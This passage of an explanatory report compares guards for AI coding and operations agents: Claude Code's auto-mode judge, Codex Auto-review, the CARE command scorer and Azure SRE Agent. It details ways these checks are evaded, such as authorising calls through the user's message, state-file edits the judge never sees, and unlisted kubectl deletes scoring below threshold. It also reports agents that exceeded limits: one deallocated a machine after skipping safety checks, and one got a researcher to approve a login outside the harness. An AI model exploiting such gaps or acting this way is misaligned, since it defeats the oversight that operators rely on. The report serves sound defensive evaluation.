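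A user's approval has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. If the agent wants to overwrite a shared branch with a force push, "you can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action. Some blocks, such as the one on sending secrets outside the organisation, stay in place regardless of what the user writes.

Grigorev agreed when the agent proposed `terraform destroy`. The judge would probably have blocked the command, because it doesn't receive the agent's messages and couldn't have determined from a bare "yes" what he was agreeing to. But if he had then typed an explicit approval, the command would probably have run, with the production state file still in the folder.

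Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent to wait for a review before deploying. The judge then blocks deployments until the user lifts the limit. But Claude Code doesn't store these limits as rules, and it may drop the message that contained one when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always apply.

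By default, the judge treats any host or namespace with "prod" in its name as sensitive. An organisation can instead describe its production namespaces, protected infrastructure and sensitive databases to the judge in plain language. This could cover a database named `checkout-db-2`, which the default would miss.

A user's request can clear a block, so what the harness puts in the user's message can change which calls auto mode allows. *Ajar* (2026), an independent comparison of agent defences, placed instructions to make particular calls in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and auto mode blocked some of those calls. Auto mode allowed every call when the same instructions were in the user's message. If a harness pastes the text of an alert into the user's message, an outsider who can influence that text might be able to authorise calls that auto mode would otherwise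 block.

A similar problem arises when one agent delegates work to another, because the first agent's instructions look like a user's request when the second agent's judge reads them. Anthropic therefore has the judge also check the task when the first agent delegates it.

### After a block

When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason as the tool result, and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Users can't change these limits.

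Claude Code originally ended the run at this point if nobody was there to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few false blocks from ending an overnight repair, but it also lets an agent keep trying to do something dangerous. As with Aurora's judge, each new attempt is another chance for the model to miss the danger, so a team that runs agents unattended should set its own limit on repeated blocks.

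### What different judges receive

A judge's input determines which mistakes it can detect and who can mislead it.

| Input | What the judge can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | Commands that are dangerous in almost any context | It can't tell whether the user asked for the action |
| The command and the user's request (Aurora) | Actions unrelated to the request | It may not connect a command with earlier steps |
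| The user's messages and the agent's tool calls (auto mode) | Dangerous actions spread over several steps | It can't check facts that the agent found in tool results |
| The full record, including the agent's own text and tool results | Whether a name or identifier came from a real query | The agent's arguments and planted instructions can mislead it |

Having the earlier tool calls helps the judge when an agent writes a script and then runs it. The command that runs the script may look harmless, but the judge can assess the script's contents from the call that wrote it.

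Leaving the agent's own text out of the judge's input keeps the agent from persuading the judge to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that a resource belongs to the user. Leaving out tool results keeps instructions planted in them from influencing the judge.

Anthropic also tested giving the judge other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made the judge worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because the longer record was harder to follow and contained the agent's own justifications. With only the tool calls, the judge missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic published no figures for these variants.

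The drawback of leaving out tool results is clearest when an agent looks up a job to cancel. The judge receives the job's identifier but not the lookup's result, so it can't check who owns the job or whether the agent made the identifier up.

Anthropic has since added selected facts to the judge's input. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and gives the judge the result. A team can also write a hook, a small program that adds a note for the judge after a tool call. For job cancellations, the hook could look up each job's owner in the scheduler. It should copy only fields that outsiders can't write, because otherwise planted text could reach the judge.

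The judge also receives the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, so a rule such as "never force push" applies to both models. But this file is often in the repository, where other people may be able to edit it. Anthropic ignores judge settings stored in a repository because someone could use them to loosen the rules, and a permissive sentence in `CLAUDE.md` could presumably loosen them too.

### Anthropic's tests in March 2026

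Anthropic published error rates for the judge when it introduced auto mode:

| Test set | Measure | Quick answer only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false blocks, but it more than doubled the miss rate on overeager actions. Without this stage, auto mode would be close to unusable. If errors are independent, the stage lowers the chance of at least one false block during a diagnosis with 40 harmless commands from 97% to 15%.

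The 17% is about 9 of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody later flagged, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the quick stage, so the results may look better than they would on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had authorized. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed change to the code), and the judge treated this as permission for a force push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no wording that did more good than harm.

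This kind of miss matters especially in operations work, where requests like "clean up" and "get it running again" are common. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode, and repeated that advice when it made auto mode the default.

### A comparison with human approval

People may review commands carefully less often than that advice assumes. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers approved or refused an agent's commands in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose.

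The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

A tester would also have added little as a second check after the judge, because the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

The artificial setting probably made the testers look worse. The systems weren't theirs, and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. An engineer responsible for a production database would have more reason to check closely. Still, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of real prompts, which suggests that many of them don't check closely.

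The test was probably also easier for the judge than real work. A clearly dangerous command inserted into a session may have nothing to do with the user's request, while an overeager action usually grows out of the request. Anthropic reports no false-block rate for the testers or the judge in this study. It published the results in its announcement of auto mode as the default, so it had an interest in a favourable comparison.

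In the same announcement, Anthropic reports on real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It included only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

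Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, so flagging more harmless sessions in auto mode would by itself lower that mode's percentage. The data are consistent with auto mode being safer than manual approval but don't establish it.

### Attacks by outside testers

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks. Anthropic then gave the judge more information, such as whether a repository is public, and added rules on handling data. The judge's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

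That total includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the results on a separate set that Apollo withheld are more informative. On that set, the improved judge caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the miss rate there had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected the false-block rate.

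For a comparison with a competitor, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The competitor was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has a similar feature called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each:

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models with auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Claude models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
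| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

The attacks in this test almost never succeeded against the Claude models even without auto mode, so it had almost nothing left to stop. Anthropic presents the test as evidence for auto mode, but it mainly shows that the models themselves resisted the attacks. Attacks on Codex succeeded about 70% less often with Auto-review, although Codex's sandbox may account for part of that drop.

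There are other reasons for caution. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out safeguards in both companies' browser products. It developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results. Zero successes in 72 scenarios would also be compatible with a true success rate of about 4% on scenarios of the same kind. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it gets past auto mode 80% of the time.

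### How Codex's Auto-review differs

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's feature as a middle way between frequent approval prompts and unrestricted access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. When it needs to do something outside those limits, a separate reviewing agent approves or refuses the request.

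OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer is accurate, because it depends on how many of the requests were harmless. OpenAI also found that Auto-review performed well on the company's own tests of dangerous actions.

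Anything the sandbox permits runs without review, and OpenAI warns that broad rules can remove the boundary that triggers review. An operations team would need to be especially careful with network access. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy that allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. If a team listed its Kubernetes API server as an expected destination, the agent might be able to delete a deployment without crossing any boundary, so the command would never reach the reviewer.

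### An independent stress test on operations tasks

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the highest published miss rate for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They tested auto mode in April 2026 on work much closer to operations, using 128 requests they wrote to cancel cluster jobs, delete stored files, delete branches or restart Kubernetes services. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many targets they covered, and whether they concerned development or production.

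Every request had a fixed list of permitted targets, and the agent had to leave other nearby targets alone. For example, a request to cancel the user's old job for ticket 4812 covered `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled each request once, in an isolated container with simulated command-line tools. It attempted 253 state-changing actions. Ji and colleagues counted an action as dangerous if it affected any target outside the list.

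| Task | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 15 | 17 | 6 | 51 |
| Delete stored files | 6 | 78 | 1 | 3 |
| Delete branches | 5 | 17 | 2 | 8 |
| Restart services | 1 | 3 | 13 | 27 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. Anthropic's own figures were 17% and 0.4%.

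Part of the difference comes from actions that never reached the judge. The simulation kept the state of its jobs, services and stored files in text files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the right command-line tool, it often edited those files directly, and auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project. These edits account for 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 115 misses.

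This route exists partly because the environment is simulated. On a real cloud account, editing a local file doesn't delete anything from storage. The closest real equivalent is a tool such as Terraform, where an edit to a project file can lead to a deletion once somebody applies the change. If the agent applies it through the shell, the judge has a chance to block it.

On the 160 actions that did reach the judge, the miss rate was still 70.3%, and the false-block rate rose to 31.9%. The main reason is probably the task design. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and the judge receives no tool results that would show who owns what. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that had alarmed somebody in ordinary work, so their danger may have been easier to recognise. Ji and colleagues say the two miss rates aren't directly comparable.

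The result still matters because such requests are realistic, as the branch clean-up and the job cancellation in Anthropic's incident log show. In the stress test, auto mode missed 17 of 22 dangerous branch deletions and 17 of 32 dangerous job cancellations.

Missing ownership information can't explain all the misses. The miss rate was highest, at 94.4%, for requests that named a single target, where the judge could have compared the command with the request. For requests covering the widest range of targets, it was 77.6%. Ji and colleagues suspect that the judge reacts to commands with many targets instead of checking whether the user authorised each one, although they warn that the mix of tasks explains part of the trend. Their suspicion fits an incident Anthropic reports from its own systems, in which auto mode stopped an agent from killing processes on roughly two thousand pods. A command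 that large is easy to recognise as dangerous, unlike one that cancels a single job belonging to a colleague.

The judge was stricter on production tasks than on development tasks, but not much more accurate. The miss rate was 88.1% in development and 74.7% in production, while the false-block rate was 9.2% in development and 34.8% in production. Many of the false blocks were legitimate restarts of production services, which are among the most common repairs. After a block, the agent sometimes retried these restarts one at a time, which inflated the number of false blocks.

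The labels add some uncertainty. Claude Opus labeled which actions were dangerous, and a human checker agreed with 44 of the 50 labels they reviewed. Changing the six disputed labels lowers the overall miss rate only to 79.6%, but the same rate of disagreement across all 253 actions would affect about 30 labels. Ji and colleagues report that none of the six disputes concerned an action on a forbidden target, so the main finding would probably still hold.

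The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 without any permission checks. For service restarts, it completed 19 of 32 safely with auto mode and 14 without checks. With one run per request, differences of this size could be due to chance.

Anthropic has since changed the judge's model and rules. For example, the judge now blocks commands on a shared cluster that reach beyond the resource the user named. That rule should help with broad commands, but it is less certain to help with a precise command aimed at the wrong job. More explicit requests might not help much. In the stress test, the miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit wording and 87.8% for the vaguest, with no steady trend in between.

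## CARE, an experiment that runs different guards on the same commands

Anthropic's evaluation of auto mode and the stress test by Ji and colleagues used different commands, and neither compared auto mode with another kind of check. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues ran eleven guards on the same set of shell commands. Nine were pattern lists, language models or similar tools. The other two were versions of their own system, CARE (Canonicalization, Attribution and Resolution Engine), which scores each command with fixed rules and asks a language model only about some borderline cases.

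### How CARE scores a command

CARE first rewrites the command's text into a standard form, without running anything. It removes needless quoting, decodes simple encodings and unwraps a command that one shell passes to another.

A parser then splits the result into programs, arguments, pipes and redirections. This lets CARE distinguish a command that runs a program from one that only searches for the program's name. A regular expression applied to the whole line may treat both the same way. If the parser fails and the text contains a high-risk word, CARE blocks the command.

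Next, CARE gives the command four scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What determines it | Examples | Default weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The program's name, plus additions for risky options | Reading a file 0; copying files locally 0.15; network transfers 0.40; destroying data 1.00 | 0.3 |
| Path | The most sensitive file involved, and whether the command reads or writes it | Reading system settings 0.10; writing them 0.70; reading or writing cloud credentials 0.85 | 0.3 |
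| Pattern | The strongest match among 139 rules for known dangerous commands | No match 0 | 0.3 |
| Structure | The riskiest construction in the syntax | A plain pipe 0.05; piping text into an interpreter 1.00 | 0.1 |

For the pattern score, CARE multiplies a rule's confidence by a weight for the rule's origin. The weight is 1.00 for the 92 rules from MITRE ATT&CK, 0.85 for the 31 rules from GTFOBins (a public catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that people can misuse to get around restrictions), and 0.60 for the 16 hand-written rules.

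CARE then adds the weighted scores:

**score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure**

It allows a command that scores below 0.15 and denies one that scores 0.35 or more. Anything in between is uncertain.

For example, `cat /etc/os-release` prints the version of the operating system. `cat` only reads, so its meaning score is 0. The file is in the folder for system settings, so reading it gives a path score of 0.10. The command has no risky structure and should match no pattern. Its total is 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.03, and CARE allows it.

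The total is a rule of thumb and not a probability. A score of 0.30 doesn't mean that 30% of such commands are dangerous.

### Borderline commands

The static version of CARE blocks every command with an uncertain score. The full version still blocks the command immediately if one of three conditions holds:

- It matches a rule from a public catalogue with a weighted confidence of at least 0.80.
- Its program belongs to a high-risk class and its meaning score is at least 0.70.
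- It writes to a protected path, or touches stored credentials at all.

The remaining commands go to a judge running on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-Coder-30B. The judge receives each command with its total score and the analyses and rules that raised the score. Unlike the judge in Claude Code's auto mode, it doesn't receive the user's request. It is prompted to answer "dangerous" when in doubt.

CARE's judge can only lift a block that the static version would have imposed. It never receives commands that score below 0.15, so it can't catch a dangerous one among them. Aurora's judge, by contrast, can only add blocks.

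One harmless command that reached CARE's judge used rsync to copy files to another server. It had a meaning score of 0.40 for a network transfer and matched a pattern worth 0.75. The weighted sum was 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.345, just under the threshold for denial, and the judge allowed the command.

### Results on 549 commands

The main test has 220 dangerous and 329 safe Bash commands. Of the dangerous commands, 137 come from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that imitate attackers, and 71 come from RedCode-Exec, a public set of attacks on coding agents. Liu and colleagues added 12 well-known attacks. The safe commands include 299 from NL2Bash, a collection that pairs English descriptions with commands, and 30 common developer commands.

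| Guard | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | Mean delay per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regular expressions | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| LLM judge | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails | 58.18% | 7.60% | 95.23 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.55% | 1.22% | 50.23 ms |
| CARE, static | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with judge | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

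For the NeMo row, Liu and colleagues gave the input rail shell commands instead of user messages and asked it whether each command was unsafe. The row therefore doesn't measure prompt-injection detection, and it is only weak evidence of how well the input rail in Aurora works.

NeMo and the LLM judge used the same Qwen model as CARE, with different prompts. With a third prompt, which told it only to follow standard safety guidelines, the model caught 63.18% of the dangerous commands and blocked 17.02% of the safe ones. The other two prompts name the kinds of danger, which probably helped reduce the false blocks.

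IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard 3 classify text in conversations. Neither company built its model to check shell commands, so the models' poor results here don't mean they classify conversations badly.

The two versions of CARE caught the same 167 dangerous commands. The judge reduced the false blocks from six to three, a difference that could easily be chance. With only three false blocks in 329 safe commands, the actual rate on similar commands could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.6%.

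The delays are also lower than most teams could expect, because Liu and colleagues ran the models on their own server with four H100 GPUs. Aurora's judge takes 200 to 500 milliseconds per command. But CARE avoids most of that delay wherever the model runs, because only 23 of the 549 commands needed its judge. If 4% of an agent's commands needed a judge as slow as Aurora's, the judge would add less than a second in total to an investigation of 40 commands, compared with 8 to 20 seconds in Aurora.

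The 26 destructive commands are probably the most relevant group for an operations team. CARE caught 23 of them, the LLM judge 22 and Granite Guardian 24, so the guards barely differed in misses, although they differed widely in false blocks. CARE's overall lead over the LLM judge came mainly from commands that touch credentials (CARE caught 35 of 38, the judge 25) and commands that reach outside the workspace (CARE caught 50 of 80, the judge 40).

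### Commands from other collections

Liu and colleagues tested their own system, and the main test probably favours it because they had tuned CARE on 1,313 other commands from the same pool, while nobody had tuned the other guards on this material. They kept close variants of a command together in either the tuning set or the test set, so CARE wasn't tested on near copies of what it had been tuned on.

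The paper also reports three tests on less familiar commands. CARE's F1 score, which combines misses and false blocks, was 86% in the main test and fell in two of these three. On 69 entries from GTFOBins, whose programs were new to CARE's rules, CARE scored 69% and the LLM judge 84%. On 123 pieces of published exploit code, CARE scored 66%, the LLM judge 74% and the 22 regular expressions 82%. The exploit code contained many stock phrases that simple patterns match well.

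The third test used 250 dangerous commands rewritten to disguise them. CARE's F1 score was 89%, slightly higher than in the main test. It caught 90.8% of the disguised commands, compared with 39.2% for the regular expressions and 98.4% for the LLM judge. But the LLM judge also blocked about a quarter of the safe commands, which lowered its F1 score to 88%.

In these tests, CARE wrongly blocked between 8.1% and 13.0% of safe commands, compared with 0.91% in the main test. About a third of the safe commands in the pool contained something that looks dangerous, such as deleting temporary files. An agent that repairs servers issues many commands like these, so the higher rates may be a better guide to operations work.

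### What each score contributes

To find out which analyses matter, Liu and colleagues switched off one score at a time in the static version.

| Version | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All four scores | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| Without meaning | 42.27% | 1.82% |
| Without path | 52.73% | 1.52% |
| Without pattern | 60.91% | 0.30% |
| Without structure | 73.18% | 1.82% |

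The paper doesn't mention lowering the thresholds to make up for the missing score, so a command can fall below 0.15 just because fewer numbers are added up. The table shows how much the tuned system depends on each score. A system designed without one of the scores might do better than the tuned system does when that score is removed.

Removing all the patterns also reduced the false blocks from six to one. Removing only the rules from MITRE ATT&CK had the same effect on false blocks, but detection fell less, to 68.18%. A rule that describes an attacker's technique can also match ordinary administration, as the Sigma rule for chattr does.

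The lower threshold has an even larger effect. When Liu and colleagues lowered it from 0.15 to 0.10, the static version caught 96.82% of the dangerous commands but blocked 23.10% of the safe ones. It caught 46 more dangerous commands and blocked 70 more safe ones than it did at 0.15.

The published scores may explain this. A program that isn't on CARE's list gets a meaning score of 0.35, which adds 0.105 to the total, and a network transfer adds 0.12. If nothing else raises the total, CARE allows both at the default threshold of 0.15 but not at 0.10. Doubling the weight on meaning also moves both groups above 0.15, and it produced the same two rates as lowering the threshold to 0.10.

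Most of CARE's 53 misses therefore seem to be commands that its rules couldn't classify well. The judge exists for uncertain cases, so sending it this group would be an obvious thing to try, but Liu and colleagues report no such test.

### Harmless tasks and agent-written attacks

A false block does less damage if the agent can finish the task another way. Liu and colleagues therefore gave an agent 300 harmless tasks, such as counting the visitors in a web server's log, with up to five turns for each.

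Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on attacks written by an agent. They gave Qwen3-Coder-30B attack requests from RedCode, and it produced 600 commands, which they ran in a Docker sandbox, an isolated environment on their server. They counted a command as realised harm if the guard allowed it and it ran successfully.

| Guard | Harmless tasks completed | Blocks during those tasks | Realised harm from 600 attack commands |
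|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.33% | 0 | 74.83% |
| 22 regular expressions | 63.67% | 5 | 72.67% |
| LLM judge | 57.67% | 176 | 51.33% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 61.33% | 108 | 53.67% |
| Granite Guardian | 49.33% | 529 | 26.33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.33% | 45 | 70.00% |
| CARE, static | 64.33% | 16 | 37.33% |
| CARE with judge | 65.33% | 4 | 52.50% |

With the LLM judge, the agent completed 23 fewer tasks than with no guard. The gap was 22 tasks when the agent had only one attempt per task, so extra turns didn't reduce it. With CARE and its judge, the agent completed as many tasks as with no guard, and with the static version of CARE it completed three fewer.

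The judge made CARE much worse at blocking the attack commands. The static version blocked 324 of the 600 commands, and the full version blocked only 232. Of the 92 extra commands that the full version allowed, 91 ran successfully. In the main test, the judge lifted only three blocks, all correctly.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge was too lenient because the same model had written the attacks. A model may classify its own phrasing as harmless because it is familiar. If so, a judge that shares a model with the agent, as it can in Aurora, would also be too lenient.

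The experiment can't confirm this. NeMo and the LLM judge used the same model too, and their realised harm was close to that of CARE with its judge. But Llama Guard 3, from a different company, allowed far more harm. Granite Guardian allowed less, mainly because it blocked 72% of the attack commands, but it also blocks a large share of harmless ones. Alternatively, the attack commands may have looked more routine than those in the main test. Separating these explanations would require running CARE on the same 600 commands with a judge from another model family, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

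The measure of harm is also crude because it counts every attack command that runs without an error, even one that was only a harmless first step. Some of the blocks the judge lifted may have been reasonable for the command on its own.

### How many blocks would be correct

In the main test, 40% of the commands are dangerous, far more than an agent would normally issue. Liu and colleagues work out what would happen if the share were 1%. Out of 10,000 commands, 100 would be dangerous, and CARE with its judge would catch about 76 of them and miss 24. It would also block about 90 of the 9,900 harmless commands (0.91%).

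Only 76 of the 166 blocks, or 46%, would therefore be correct. The static version would make about 180 false blocks, and 30% of its blocks would be correct. The LLM judge would catch 67 dangerous commands and block about 1,114 harmless ones, so about 6% of its blocks would be correct.

The 1% is an illustration, and the real share of dangerous commands may be lower. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage infrastructure, flags 27 of 16,511 recorded commands as risky, or 0.16%. Most of the flagged commands probed the benchmark's scoring system, and only three were destructive file operations. *InfraBench* warns that these counts aren't a calibrated risk rate. If 0.16% of commands were dangerous, about 12% of CARE's blocks would be correct.

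These calculations use the false-block rate from the main test. On the other collections, CARE's rate was 8% to 13%, and at that rate it would block about 800 to 1,300 of 10,000 harmless commands.

### Similar tests with different answers

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested some of the same kinds of guard on 300 agent actions, including shell commands, file operations and web requests. A list of 50 regular expressions again blocked no harmless actions but missed most of the dangerous ones (88.4%).

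In Yang's test, NeMo's result was the opposite of its result in CARE's. Using DeepSeek-V3 and a different prompt, NeMo missed none of the dangerous actions but flagged 96.2% of the harmless ones. Yang attributes this to NeMo's design, not its tuning. The prompt, or the way the software read the model's answers, is a more likely cause, because DeepSeek-V3 flagged only 7.5% of harmless actions when Yang asked it directly, and NeMo blocked only 7.6% of safe commands in CARE's test.

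Yang also tested a system with a judge that could make a decision stricter but never more lenient. Adding the judge reduced the miss rate from 5.4% to 0.8% but raised the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. Like Liu and colleagues, Yang was testing his own system, and he also assigned the labels.

The prototype shell aegish, which has a language model check every command that a person types, comes with a benchmark of nine models. It tests whether each model blocks 676 harmful commands from GTFOBins and accepts 496 harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash did best, blocking 97.8% of the harmful commands, and three other models blocked more than 95%: Llama Primus, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. All nine accepted at least 96.8% of the harmless commands.

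These results look much better than the LLM judge's 67% detection in CARE's test, but the tests differ. The aegish prompt contains a long list of rules and examples that closely match the kinds of misuse in GTFOBins. The developer of aegish also removed harmless commands that the rules would block, and counted a warning on a harmless command as acceptance. The high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of how aegish handles harmless commands that look dangerous.

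Larger models did no better on this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked 92.0% of the harmful commands and cost 11.5 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash. Some of its misses were empty answers caused by Anthropic's safety filters. Counting those as blocks would raise its rate to 95.1%. These results give some support to Arvo AI's advice to use a small model as Aurora's judge, at least for commands that are dangerous wherever they run.

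*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) shows how much the wording of the rules matters. Beno tested two general models and 22 decision models, which return a probability for each rule instead of writing text. The tool calls were invented, and some were harmless ones made to resemble dangerous ones. With a one-sentence definition of each rule, a model called Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of the rule violations and interrupted 30.6% of the harmless actions. When Beno added examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover, the model detected 98.2% of the violations and interrupted 4.8% of the harmless actions.

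Moving CARE's threshold reduces either misses or false blocks but increases the other, whereas clearer rules reduced both. The effect also held for Jev on 16 new scenarios, where interruptions fell from 15 to 4 out of 60 harmless actions. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells this kind of product. Language models wrote and labelled the test cases. Even a guard that interrupts 4.8% of harmless commands would interrupt most investigations of 40 such commands, if its errors were independent.

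### The lack of kubectl and cloud tests

CARE checks each Bash command separately, without using the conversation or earlier commands. Liu and colleagues say it can't recognise an attack spread over several steps, although each step still has to pass the check. They mention kubectl only once, in a side test of other shells, and report no separate results for cloud commands. An operations team therefore can't use the 76% detection rate to estimate how many dangerous deletions CARE would catch in a cluster.

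Liu and colleagues print only a sample of the roughly 250 program names that CARE recognises. If kubectl isn't among them, the published scores suggest that `kubectl delete namespace staging` would get 0.105 for its meaning and 0 for its path. CARE would then allow it without sending it to the judge, unless a pattern matched. `kubectl get pods` would get the same score.

The web request that deleted PocketOS's database might also have passed. CARE classes curl as a network transfer, which adds 0.12 to the score, so the request would have reached the judge only if it had matched a pattern or something else had added to its score.

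CARE can also block routine repairs. It groups systemctl with programs that attackers use to keep their access to a machine, which gives a service restart a meaning score of 0.80 and a total score of at least 0.24. Because systemctl appears to belong to a high-risk class, CARE would block the restart without consulting the judge. The code may contain exceptions that the published tables leave out, so a team should run its own common commands through CARE before relying on it.

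Yang includes a batch of 200 cases covering Kubernetes, Terraform, Docker and automated release systems, and his rules gave the right answer in 95.5% of them. But when a case exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the case in the test. He doesn't give a separate result for Kubernetes.

*InfrastructureSentinel*, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise paper by Kumar, Tripathy and colleagues (AAAI 2026), comes closer to operations work but doesn't fill the gap. Its guard uses a language model to apply written policies at four points, from the user's message to an audit after the action. Just before a tool runs, the guard also checks the system's current state, such as whether a database is being backed up, whereas CARE has no information about that state.

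The guard was tested on the company's high-performance computing systems and on simulated tools, with no results reported for kubectl or a cloud provider's command-line client. Detection rates are given only as lower bounds, such as "above 76%" for command injection, and the false positive rate is given as under 10%. The lowest bound, above 50%, is for violations of policies that depend on the time, the user's role or the state of the system, as many operations rules do. The number of test cases isn't given, so a reader can't tell how precise these figures are.

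Realistic environments for such a test exist. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) lists four benchmarks that run operations agents against live systems: ITBench, AIOpsLab, SREGym and SRE-Marathon. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) records a violation whenever an agent tries to read a secret, delete a namespace or edit one of the benchmark's own rules. But it scores the agent, so it doesn't measure how many of those attempts a guard would have stopped or how many legitimate repairs the guard would have blocked.

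A team could build a guard test from these environments by saving every command the agents propose and labelling each one by its effect. The labels would have to include the environment because, as *SABER* (2026) points out, resetting a database can be routine in development and catastrophic in production. The team would also have to run the doubtful commands in a copy of the system to see what they change. This is much more work than labelling a list of Bash commands, which may be why the published tests rely on such lists.

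## Azure SRE Agent, which enforces limits outside the agent's environment

Whether a command is dangerous often depends on facts outside the command, such as what a server is for and whether anyone is using it. Microsoft ran into this problem with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs systems on its Azure cloud. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running. The agent became available to all customers in March 2026. *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* (Jain, 2026) reports that Microsoft had deployed more than 1,300 of these agents across its own services and that they had mitigated more than 35,000 incidents.

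In August 2026, after a year of running the agent in production, Microsoft described four failures that had changed its design.

### A virtual machine shut down after three of five checks

One of the agent's jobs was to deallocate virtual machines, which means shutting them down and releasing the hardware they run on. Its instructions required five safety checks first. During one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a memory of an earlier case in which deallocation had been safe and deallocated the machine.

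Microsoft doesn't report what the machine was used for or whether the shutdown did any damage. The command was valid, and the agent had both permission and instructions to deallocate machines. The command would have been identical after five successful checks, and the agent lacked only the evidence that this machine was safe to shut down.

Most of the checks in the earlier cases would have let the command through. An input rail would have detected no hostile text, and a deallocation matches no attack signature. A denylist entry for deallocation would have stopped the agent from doing the job. An LLM judge given the command and the request would find them consistent. The judge in Claude Code's auto mode also receives the earlier tool calls, so it might detect that two checks never ran. But it doesn't receive tool results, so if the agent had called all five checks and two had failed, the record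 would have looked complete.

Human approval didn't help either, because the agent acted through a route that the approval rule didn't cover.

### Why Microsoft moved the controls

The other three failures involved credentials and data. When the agent's access to GitHub expired during a test, it got a researcher to approve a new login instead of going through the harness. It sent a test image to an outside service that could read the image's text. It also saved a customer's credential to its memory, with a note never to use it. None of the four failures involved an attacker.

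Microsoft still uses narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval. But if a person has to approve every action, that person is still operating the system. Instructions in a prompt don't guarantee what the agent will do, and if a check runs in the agent's own environment, the agent can read it, change it or stop it.

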